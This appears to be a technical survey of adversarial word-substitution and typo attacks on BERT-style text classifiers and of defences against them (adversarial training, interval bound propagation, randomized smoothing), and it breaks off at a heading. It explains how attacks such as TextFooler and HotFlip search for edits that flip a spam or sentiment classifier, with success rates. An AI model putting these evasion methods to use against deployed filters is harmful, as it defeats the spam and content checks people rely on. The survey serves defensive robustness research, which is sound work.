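# Randomized smoothing and adversarial training for text classifiers: objectives, costs and effects on accuracy

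## Text classifiers, adversarial edits and how robustness is measured

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, labels messages as spam or legitimate. Such classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary text and still be easy to fool. A spammer can swap a few words or misspell one, and the filter may label the message legitimate even though its meaning is unchanged to a human reader. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust on a text when no permitted alteration changes its correct answer. Much of the research on defences has focused on adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training fits the classifier to the most damaging edit that a search can find. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly edited copies of the text, takes a vote, and uses the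 result to derive a provable bound on robustness.

Changing one word can be enough to change a text classifier's output. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a neural network to label film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled a review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

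### From text to label

Most of the classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. RoBERTa is a later model of the same design. A developer then fine-tunes the pretrained model by continuing its training on texts labelled for the task. Fine-tuning needs little data. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 4,459 phone messages, and it correctly classified 98.75% of 558 held-out messages.

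A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a rarer word. The model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of numbers (768 in the standard BERT). Its layers turn the embeddings into one score per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. One run from text to scores is a forward pass, and researchers often measure the computation an attack or defence requires by counting forward passes.

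Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which grows as the model's scores depart from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's internal numbers. A backward pass computes the gradient by working from the loss back through the layers, and training adjusts the numbers in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

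The same calculation can run back to the embeddings, where it gives the direction in which a small shift of a word's vector would do the most harm. An attacker on images can follow such a gradient almost directly, because a pixel can take a slightly different value. In text, the shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the attacker has to choose among replacement words.

### What the attacker may change

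Every claim of robustness is relative to some list of permitted edits. The perturbation set of a text contains the original and every edited version that an attacker may submit. Researchers define this set in three main ways.

The narrowest in its choice of words is synonym substitution. For a text x of L words, let S(x, i) be the words allowed at position i, including the word already there. The perturbation set is then

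B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

Jia and colleagues drew S, the set of allowed replacements for each word, from the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep opposites apart. They then used a language model to remove replacements that made the sentence implausible. Every word may change at once, so the choices multiply, and ten words with five choices each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 texts. For the film reviews in their experiments, the median number of possible texts per review was 10³¹. Checking them all for one such review would take about 300 trillion years at a billion forward passes a second.

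Capping the number of changes makes the set of variants smaller, but the set grows quickly as the cap rises. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted the variants that keyboard typos could produce from single sentences in film reviews in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. The largest set held 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three.

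Synonym sets also depend on a thesaurus, and the attacker may use a different one. For this reason, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, object to defences that assume knowledge of the attacker's list. A perturbation set based on Hamming distance avoids this assumption. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so the set of radius d contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words, whatever the new words are. For a 44-word news item and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a radius of two already gives about 2.4 trillion texts. However, many of those texts no longer mean the same thing as the original. "Good" can become "bad", for example, so a classifier that gives the same answer across the whole set will sometimes be wrong.

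Substitutions of either kind keep the text the same length, but an attacker can also insert or delete words. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a guarantee covering only substitutions no longer applies once a single word is inserted. They show a spam message that an attack program altered by inserting words, with an edit distance of two from the original.

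The edit-distance set of a given radius contains the Hamming set of the same radius. A synonym set may allow forty words to change at once, each only to a near neighbour, while a Hamming set of radius three allows up to three words to be replaced by any others. A guarantee over one of these two sets therefore does not imply a guarantee over the other.

### How a greedy attack searches

Attackers, like defenders, cannot enumerate these sets, so most of the common attacks are greedy. They change one word at a time and do not revisit earlier changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which has become a standard test. It needs no access to the model's internals and works by submitting texts and observing the label and confidence scores.

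TextFooler first ranks the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn, runs the classifier on what remains, and records the fall in the score of the correct label Y:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the label, the formula for its influence also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler leaves common function words out of the ranking to protect the grammar. It then takes the most influential word and collects up to 50 close neighbours from an embedding space built for finding synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that shift the meaning too far, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. The classifier scores every remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, TextFooler keeps the one of these closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers confidence in the original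 label and moves on to the next word.

For a text of L words with K candidates per word, the replacement stage takes at most about K × L forward passes, while trying every combination would take K^L. With 44 words and 50 candidates per word, that is 2,200 passes compared with about 5.7 × 10^74.

Most measurements of attack and defence use two public datasets. AG News contains short news items under four topics (world, sport, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Jin and colleagues report average lengths of 43 words for AG News and 215 for IMDB, while Huang, Marchant and colleagues, counting differently, report 37.8 and 231.2. By either count, the average IMDB review gives an attacker at least five times as many places to make a change.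 Huang, Marchant and colleagues concede that few people have a motive to attack a classifier of film reviews, so they also use datasets of spam and unreliable news.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four topics, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB. It changed 22% of the words in the news items and 6.1% of those in the reviews, and needed an average of 357 and 1,134 queries to the model, respectively. Some of the drop may come from edits that changed the meaning of the text. However, the labels that human judges gave to original and altered versions of one-sentence film reviews agreed 92% of the time, so such edits could explain only a few points of the roughly 80-point drops.

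The damage comes from the search for effective edits. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked the positions at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of the AG News items correctly. In a much smaller test, Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed series of edits (digits for letters, stray spaces, a polite closing phrase) to a few spam messages without any search, and none passed as legitimate.

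Two other greedy attacks recur in comparisons of defences. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines word replacement with misspellings, inserted spaces and look-alike characters ("fo0lish"). *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) chooses replacements that suit the surrounding sentence by using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. TextBugger's inserted spaces complicate word-level guarantees because splitting one word into two counts as a substitution plus an insertion.

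### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration within a given limit changes the prediction. When the limit is a number of edits, a text's certified radius is the largest number its proof covers. The spam example from *CERT-ED* had a certified radius of three, so the proof covered the two-edit alteration and all others of up to three edits. Randomized smoothing computes certificates from random samples, so they hold with a stated confidence, which was 95% in *CERT-ED*.

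None of these is quite the quantity of interest, which Jia and colleagues call robust accuracy: the share of texts for which the model is right on every member of the perturbation set. Computing it directly would require the enumeration that the counts above rule out. If attack and certificate refer to the same perturbation set, though, the two measurable figures enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

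The right-hand inequality holds because an attack examines only a small part of the set, so it may miss an edit that changes the classifier's answer. *SAFER* (2020), a randomized-smoothing method for synonym substitution, similarly notes that a defence without a proof may eventually fall to a stronger attacker. The gap in the left-hand inequality arises because the proofs use conservative approximations, so a text without a certificate may still be safe.

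When there are few enough possible edits to test them all, accuracy under attack can be compared with true robust accuracy. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a small network adversarially against typos and tested it with up to three typos per sentence. Its accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose its changes, but only 25.8% under exhaustive search. HotFlip had therefore missed a harmful edit in about two thirds of the sentences that survived it. For example, it missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flips the prediction from negative to positive. With synonyms, which allow far fewer edits, the same kind of training gave 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under exhaustive search. Attacks seem to overestimate robustness more when they leave more of the possible edits untested.

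Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it can be as uninformative as the upper bound from an attack. Jia and colleagues certified their networks by interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value that any permitted substitution could produce. A network trained on IMDB with extra, randomly substituted copies of each review had 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy was somewhere between the two. A network trained to keep the ranges narrow had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy.

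Accuracy under attack also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, with at most 50 candidates per word, a minimum similarity to the original and a cap on queries. Under those limits, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of their undefended BERT to 19.1% on AG News, while Jin and colleagues had reported 12.5% for theirs. Scores from different papers are comparable only when the attacks were subject to the same limits. Similarly, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the attack stays within the set of edits that the certificate covers. An attack that uses typos can push accuracy below the certified figure for synonyms without contradicting the certificate.

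## Adversarial training: fitting the classifier to the worst edit that can be found

An attacker who can choose among millions of versions of a text will submit the most damaging one, so the goal of adversarial training is for the classifier to learn from that version. Ordinary training lowers the loss on texts as people wrote them. Adding randomly edited copies lowers the loss on typical edits, but the classifier can still fail on the one edit that a search finds. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues saw this when they exhaustively tested keyboard typos. Their normally trained network stayed correct on 10.3% of sentences. Adding randomly misspelled copies to the training data raised that share to only 13.7%, while adversarial training with HotFlip raised it to 25.8%.

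The formal version of the idea is a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

θ denotes all the adjustable numbers in the model, and f_θ is the classifier they define. The text x and its correct label y come from the data distribution D, and E is the average over D. B(x) is the perturbation set, and L is the loss. For each text, the maximum is the current model's highest loss on any permitted version of that text. The worst-case objective is the average of these highest losses, and training adjusts θ to minimize it.

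Training alternates between the inner maximization, which searches for the most damaging version of each text in a batch, and an ordinary gradient step on θ with those versions held fixed. Each gradient step changes the model, so the search starts afresh for the next batch.

Random changes are a poor substitute for searching for the worst edit. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so randomly shifting a text's embeddings barely changes the loss. The IMDB reviews they used averaged 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so an average review has 61,184 dimensions. The part of a random shift that lies along the gradient is typically about 1/√61,184, or 0.4%, of the shift's length, and half the time it lowers the loss.

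The methods below differ mainly in what they put in place of the exact inner maximum, which would require enumerating the perturbation set.

### Following the gradient through the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues avoided the search over words by letting the adversary add a small vector to the embeddings. Write X for the embeddings of a text, laid end to end, and δ for a shift of them. Their adversary takes one step:

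δ = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇_X L(f_θ(X), y)

Dividing the gradient g by its length ‖g‖ and multiplying by ε gives a shift of length ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss were linear around X, no other shift of that length would increase it more. A network could make the shift negligible by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

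The loss is not linear, so a single step can miss higher points nearby. Projected gradient ascent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The literature usually calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD.)

δₜ₊₁ = Π_ε( δₜ + α g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ )

In this formula, g(δₜ) is the gradient at the shifted embeddings X + δₜ, and α is the step length. The projection Π_ε keeps the shift inside a ball of radius ε by shrinking any longer shift to length ε. After K steps, training updates θ using the loss at the final shifted embeddings.

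Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, noticed that this procedure wastes information. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also supply the gradient for θ at almost no extra cost, but projected gradient ascent uses the θ gradient only at the end. FreeLB collects it at every step. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a small random shift δ₀.
2. Compute the loss at the current shifted embeddings, and add 1/K of its θ gradient to a running total.
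3. Move the shift up the gradient by α and project it back into the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K rounds, then update θ once with the total.

The procedure approximately solves

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ (1/K) Σₜ₌₀^(K−1) max_{δₜ ∈ Iₜ} L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y) ]

where Iₜ is the region that t steps can reach from δ₀ without leaving the ball. The effect is like training on a batch K times as large. The average also softens the worst case, because it includes the random starting point. With three steps, a third of the training signal comes from a shift that no search has improved.

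Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. Zhu and colleagues keep the same selection for all K steps, because otherwise each step would increase the loss of a different network.

All of this work originally aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks. Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a way to make classifiers generalize better from their training texts, noting that a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2021) had the same aim. It returned to a single gradient step but shifted the model's whole table of word embeddings, so every occurrence of a word in the batch moved in the same way.

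Li, Xu and colleagues then tested such methods as defences and concluded that the usual ball, with a radius of about 0.01, was too small. Their variant, FreeLB++, drops the projection and takes more steps. The shift still has a limit, because each step has length α. By the triangle inequality, a search that starts from zero satisfies

‖δₜ‖ ≤ tα

so the number of steps now determines how far the search can go. Accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps, and accuracy on unmodified text at five. Both fell when the search ran longer. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the shifted embeddings by then no longer resemble the original text, so the model learns from examples unlike any it will meet.

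### When a shifted embedding matches no word

An adversary who can shift embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text only if the ball of allowed shifts includes the changes that text edits can produce. Zhu and colleagues argue that the first adversary is strictly stronger because it can make changes that no text can produce. But replacing a word moves its embedding to that of the new word, and a ball of radius 0.01 is unlikely to contain any other word's embedding. A model can therefore have a low loss throughout the ball and a high loss on the nearest synonym.

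Widening the ball enough to include real synonyms may also bring in words that ought to change the label. In the network that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial shifts, "bad" was one of the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since both adjectives go with the same nouns. Most of the ball's volume also corresponds to no word, so the classifier trains partly on inputs that no attacker can submit.

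The examples are also impossible to check, because nobody can read a shifted embedding the way they would read an edited review to see whether it is still positive. The developer has to assume that the label still holds. Zhu and colleagues reply that real edits are hard to check too, because the meaning of a replacement depends on its context and judging it takes human evaluators.

In practice, the shifts help against word substitution. FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 51.5%, although its training included no edited text. This is good evidence that the method works against this attack, but the size of such a gain can't be predicted from the objective.

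### Training on real substitutions

A more direct approach is to run a word-substitution attack on the training texts and train on the edited texts it returns. Jia and colleagues left this out of their 2019 comparison because searching at every training step would have been too slow. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) designed an attack for this training that takes less computation, and called the method A2T, for "Attacking to Training".

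TextFooler's word ranking takes one forward pass per word. A2T instead ranks words by the gradient of the loss at each word's embedding eᵢ:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{eᵢ} L‖₁

The subscript 1 means that A2T adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A2T scores every word with one forward and one backward pass. It then draws replacements from the same kind of embedding space as TextFooler, but checks their meaning with a smaller sentence-comparison model that needs a tenth of the memory.

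The model first trains for one epoch, a complete pass over the data, on unmodified texts. Before each of three further epochs, A2T shuffles the training texts and attacks them one after another until its successful adversarial texts amount to 20% of the training set. For the 20,000 IMDB reviews that Yoo and Qi trained on, that is 4,000 texts per epoch. The model then trains on the originals and the adversarial texts together:

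min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(f_θ(x), y) + L(f_θ(A(x)), y) ]

where A(x) is the text that the attack returns. Yoo and Qi generate the texts before the epoch because the attack's own language model and a classifier in training do not fit on the same graphics processor.

This schedule only loosely approximates the min-max objective. The attack runs against the model from the start of the epoch, so the adversarial texts it produces become outdated as training proceeds. Most training texts have no adversarial counterpart in a given epoch, although Yoo and Qi found that training on fewer adversarial texts often worked better. A2T also skips any text on which its attack fails, even though a greedy search can miss a harmful edit.

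Every example is a text that an attacker could submit, but its quality depends on where the replacement words come from. Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes them from a masked language model. These words fit the sentence better but are more likely to change its meaning. Training with either attack reduced the success of the other, so the added robustness was not limited to the attack used in training.

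### Searching among blends of synonyms

Other researchers kept the gradient search but confined it to the region around a word's synonyms. Suppose the permitted words at position i, including the original, are s₁ to s_T, with embeddings v(s₁) to v(s_T). Their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ v(sⱼ), with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

A weight of 1 on a single word gives that word's embedding, and any other choice of weights gives a blend. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue that the hull is the best region to search because it is the smallest convex set that contains every permitted word, and a gradient search can move through it smoothly.

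Their method, ASCC, searches over the weights. It writes them as

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵₖ)

and runs gradient ascent on the numbers ŵⱼ, which may take any value. The formula always yields valid weights, so the search cannot leave the hull and needs no projection.

The search can still end on a blend, such as half "film" and half "movie", which no attacker could submit. ASCC therefore subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, from the adversary's score. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and reaches log T when all T words share it equally, so the penalty favours real words over blends. When Dong and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy under PWWS, another greedy synonym attack, fell from 75.7% to 61.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that training is less effective when the examples don't match real words.

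The hull also changes how the embeddings are trained. A blend depends on the embeddings of all the words in it, so one update moves a group of synonyms together, whereas with a ball it moves only the word that was in the text. Dong and colleagues used the embeddings trained with ASCC as the starting point for a network with no other defence, which kept 73.4% accuracy under attack.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) had used the hull a year earlier. Its method, DNE, draws the starting weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over weights that sum to one. One setting controls whether the draws fall near single words or near the average of them all. Gradient ascent then adjusts the weights to increase the loss, and training uses every point along the path.

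DNE also widens the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, because an attacker may have replaced word a with word b. A classifier that receives only b will look up the synonyms of b, which may differ from those of a. At prediction time, DNE averages the model's scores over random blends. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as randomized smoothing, but it computes no certificate, and Li, Xu and colleagues group it with ASCC as a form of adversarial training.

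*Less is More* (2023) also searches the hull, but without using the loss gradient. Instead, it shifts the weights towards replacements that lower the frequency of the text's single words or word pairs.

A hull's protection is limited by the quality of the synonym list used to build it. Li, Xu and colleagues found that ASCC's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 39.0% when the defender trained on the attacker's list and 28.2% when the two lists differed.

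### Why low training loss proves little

All of these methods replace the inner maximum with the best point that a search happens to find. If the search returns a permitted edit x̂, then by the definition of a maximum

L(f_θ(x̂), y) ≤ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y)

The loss computed during adversarial training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training reduces this bound, but the worst-case loss does not necessarily fall with it.

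Suppose a text has a thousand permitted versions, and the model's loss is below 0.1 on all but one. On that one the loss is 3.0, so the model gives the correct label a probability of about 5%. If the search misses that version, the highest loss it finds is below 0.1, and the next update corrects almost nothing. A low loss can therefore result from a failed search, although a high loss on a real edit does prove that the model has a weakness.

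Training can make the search less effective. Zhu and colleagues cite work on images in which training with few ascent steps produced a highly irregular loss surface. A short gradient search makes little progress on such a surface, but a stronger attack still finds the harmful points.

Text adds a difficulty of its own. HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing word a with word b from the gradient at a:

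(e_b − e_a) · ∇_{e_a} L

The estimate is reliable for small changes to the input, but replacing a word is a large change. This helps explain why HotFlip missed so many harmful typos in the exhaustive test by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues.

Even the inequality above can fail for training on shifted embeddings. X + δ usually corresponds to no member of B(x), so its loss may be higher or lower than that of the worst real edit. The exact maximum over a convex hull would be an upper bound on the worst real edit's loss, because the hull contains every permitted word, but gradient ascent may not reach that maximum, so the loss it finds may not be an upper bound.

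A model can also become more resistant to adversarial perturbations on its training texts than on new ones. Miyato and colleagues observed that adversarial training on labelled data eventually overfits "even the task of resisting adversarial perturbations".

### Bounding the worst case from above

Interval bound propagation instead computes an upper bound on the inner maximum, the worst-case loss, and training then lowers that bound. In 2019, Jia et al. and Huang, Stanforth et al. brought the technique from images to text.

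Jia and colleagues begin by drawing a box around the embeddings of the permitted words. For each coordinate, the lower edge ℓ is the smallest value that any permitted word has there, and the upper edge u is the largest. The calculation then passes through the network one layer at a time. If a unit computes z = a·x + b and its inputs lie between ℓ and u, let m = (ℓ + u)/2 be the midpoint and r = (u − ℓ)/2 the half-width. The output then satisfies

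a·m + b − |a|·r ≤ z ≤ a·m + b + |a|·r

Activation functions that only ever increase map the two ends of a range to the ends of a new range. The last layer yields a range for the score of each label. The worst conceivable outcome gives the correct label its lowest score and every other label its highest, and the cross-entropy for that outcome is an upper bound U_θ(x, y) on the loss. Training minimizes a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound:

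min_θ Σ_(x,y) [ (1 − κ) L(f_θ(x), y) + κ U_θ(x, y) ]

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bound.

A prediction is certified if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, because no permitted substitution can then change the prediction. The proof uses no random sampling, so it holds with certainty for the stated perturbation set.

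When the attacker may change only a few symbols, a box around every word is wasteful, since it allows all the words to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a tighter region. Suppose the attacker may make up to d substitutions. They take every version of the text with exactly one substitution and scale its difference from the original X by d. Now take an edited text X′ whose d substitutions shift the embeddings by c₁, …, c_d. It satisfies

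X′ = X + c₁ + … + c_d = (1/d) [ (X + d c₁) + … + (X + d c_d) ]

so it is an average of scaled versions and lies in their convex hull. A text with fewer substitutions lies there too, because the hull includes X itself. The method can thus cover every combination of edits from a list of single edits.

On the typo task, the network trained this way classified every permitted version correctly for 73.1% of the sentences. This is nearly three times the share for adversarial training with HotFlip, but the training also lowered accuracy on unmodified text.

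The bound is useful only if it is tight, and interval arithmetic loosens it. Suppose a word has two permitted embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which match no word. A unit that adds the two coordinates outputs 1 for either embedding, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from 0 to 2. If a second unit computes the same sum and a later unit subtracts one sum from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the sums as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2.

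Training can reduce this slack by favouring weights that keep the ranges narrow. Jia and colleagues enlarged the boxes gradually from zero to full size. When they started at full size instead, their convolutional network's certified accuracy was five points lower. They also had to let the model transform the word embeddings before drawing the boxes. Without that step, certified accuracy never passed 52.2% on their development data.

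Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler way to obtain a certificate, because swapping one synonym for another would not change the classifier's output. But when Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

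### The difficulty with large pretrained models

The bounds become looser as the calculation passes through more layers. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with a convolutional network but 63.0% with an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and so applies a much longer chain of operations. The standard BERT has twelve layers, each with several operations.

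Attention, the mechanism by which BERT relates words to one another, loosens the bounds further. To calculate how much one word should draw on another, BERT multiplies 64 pairs of numbers, adds the products and divides by 8. If each number can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the result can lie anywhere between −8 and 8. BERT then turns these results into shares by taking exponentials, and the bounds on a word's share run from almost 0 to almost 1, so they rule out very few possible values.

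Pretraining is a further obstacle, because interval bounds are informative mainly for networks trained to keep them narrow. For the convolutional network with ordinary training, Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of reviews. A pretrained model's value lies in its weights, which were learned without this constraint. The method also needs the positions in the original and edited texts to line up, and they no longer do if BERT's tokenizer splits a synonym into more tokens than the original word.

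Zhou and colleagues note an early extension of bound propagation to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but they judge such techniques hard to scale. When Li, Xu and colleagues compared defences on BERT in 2021, they described interval bound propagation but reported no results for it. Worst-case training that gives a certificate has therefore had little effect on the models that most developers fine-tune.

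### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the same techniques to other language models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) mentions MixAT, a 2025 method that trains text-generating models on both paraphrased attacks and embedding shifts. The paper itself studies models that score text. These include retrievers and rerankers, which choose passages in response to a search query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first.

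Their embedding method would be familiar to a reader of the 2016 paper. It starts from a random shift inside a ball, takes a single projected gradient step, and adds the loss at the shifted point to the ordinary loss. Alongside it, they train on word swaps chosen by HotFlip and on simple misspellings. For these, they add a penalty whenever the edited text x′ scores higher than the original x:

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

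where s is the model's score. They also train on texts with an unrelated sentence inserted, an attack that neither embedding shifts nor word swaps had prepared the models for.

Tamber and colleagues use training attacks that take one step and test attacks that take up to 512. The attack scores 256 candidate texts at each step, or up to 131,072 in all. They report that models could look misleadingly robust when the attack had a smaller budget, as expected from the lower-bound argument. They also found that existing forms of adversarial training often fail to protect against kinds of attack not used in training. Training on several kinds at once could give stronger protection than any single method, even against the attack that method targeted.

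## Randomized smoothing: voting over random edits and proving a bound

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the edits that one search method finds, but someone may later write a better method. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes an arms race in which defences without a proof work only against specific attacks and fail once an attacker adapts. Randomized smoothing is meant to give a guarantee that covers every edit within a stated limit, including edits that no existing program would find.

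*SAFER* is also designed to work on whatever model a developer already uses, including models like BERT that are too deep for interval bound propagation. It needs only the labels that a model returns, and the same proof applies to a small convolutional network, a network that reads single characters, and BERT.

### The smoothed classifier

The method comes from research on images. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) borrowed from differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much one person's record can affect a published result. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved a tight bound for Gaussian noise.

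The construction starts with an ordinary model f, the base classifier, and a random way of editing an input, φ. For each label c, let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns c on a randomly edited copy of x:

p_c(x) = Pr[ f(z) = c ], where z is drawn from φ(x)

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest p_c(x). This is in effect a vote over all possible random edits, weighted by their probability. The winning label's share of the vote is p_A, and the runner-up's share is p_B.

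For an image, φ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for any change to the image of length less than

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10, R is about 0.64. The formula contains two vote shares and the amount of noise, and nothing about the network.

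The proof works because noisy copies of two similar images overlap. A given noisy image could have come from either original, and the base classifier labels it the same way in both cases. An attacker who makes a small change can therefore affect only the part of the vote where the two sets of noisy copies differ. Methods for text need random edits that create the same kind of overlap between edited copies of similar sentences.

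### Synonyms: the overlap argument

*SAFER* replaces every word at random with a word from a fixed pool. Let P(w) be the pool for word w, and S(w) the set of synonyms that the attacker may use in its place. For each word, *SAFER* computes the smallest overlap between its pool and the pool of any of its synonyms:

q_w = min_{w′ ∈ S(w)} |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|

Suppose an attacker turns a text x into x′ by swapping synonyms. *SAFER* assumes that the pools of a word and its synonyms are the same size, so any random text whose words all lie in both sets of pools is equally likely to come from x or from x′. Such texts make up at least the product of the overlaps, and on them the two votes are identical. Only the remainder can differ, which gives *SAFER*'s main theorem:

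|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − q_{x₁} · q_{x₂} · … · q_{x_L}

If the attacker may change at most R words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps.

At worst, the winning label loses q_X of the vote and the runner-up gains all of it. The prediction therefore has a certificate whenever

p_A − p_B > 2 q_X

For example, suppose a text has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98, meaning that the word and its least similar synonym share 98 words out of pools of 100. The product of the overlaps is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, so q_X is about 0.183 and the margin has to exceed 0.366. A vote of 70 to 30 is enough to certify the prediction because its margin is 0.40, but a vote of 65 to 35 has a margin of 0.30 and leaves the prediction uncertified, although it may still be safe.

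*SAFER* shows that for any pair of vote shares, some base classifier produces those shares and loses the full q_X under attack. No proof can therefore give a stronger guarantee from the vote shares alone, and certifying the second case would require more information about the model.

Overlaps are multiplied across words, so small losses compound quickly. With an overlap of 0.98 per word, the product falls below one half once 35 words are replaceable, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified. An average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so almost all of its overlaps must be very close to 1 for it to be certified.

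*SAFER* achieves this by grouping each word with its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. If the group has no more than 100 members, every word in it gets the whole group as its pool. The pools are then identical, so their overlap is exactly 1 and a swap inside the group cannot change the vote. In larger groups, each word's pool contains only the 100 members nearest to it, because chains of synonyms eventually connect "good" to "bad", as Jia and colleagues found.

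Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the pool. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it was 65.6% with pools of 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Small pools overlap too little, while very large ones change the text so much that the base classifier often misclassifies it.

Under *SAFER*'s synonym sets, which allowed every word to change at once, the interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews. Smoothing certified only 1.4 points more with the same kind of convolutional network. The larger gain came from switching to BERT, which smoothing made possible and which raised certified accuracy to 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, smoothing with the convolutional network certified only 24.9%, and the interval method 14.0%.

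The proof does not cover words outside the synonym table, and *SAFER* leaves attacks that use them to future work.

### Hiding words

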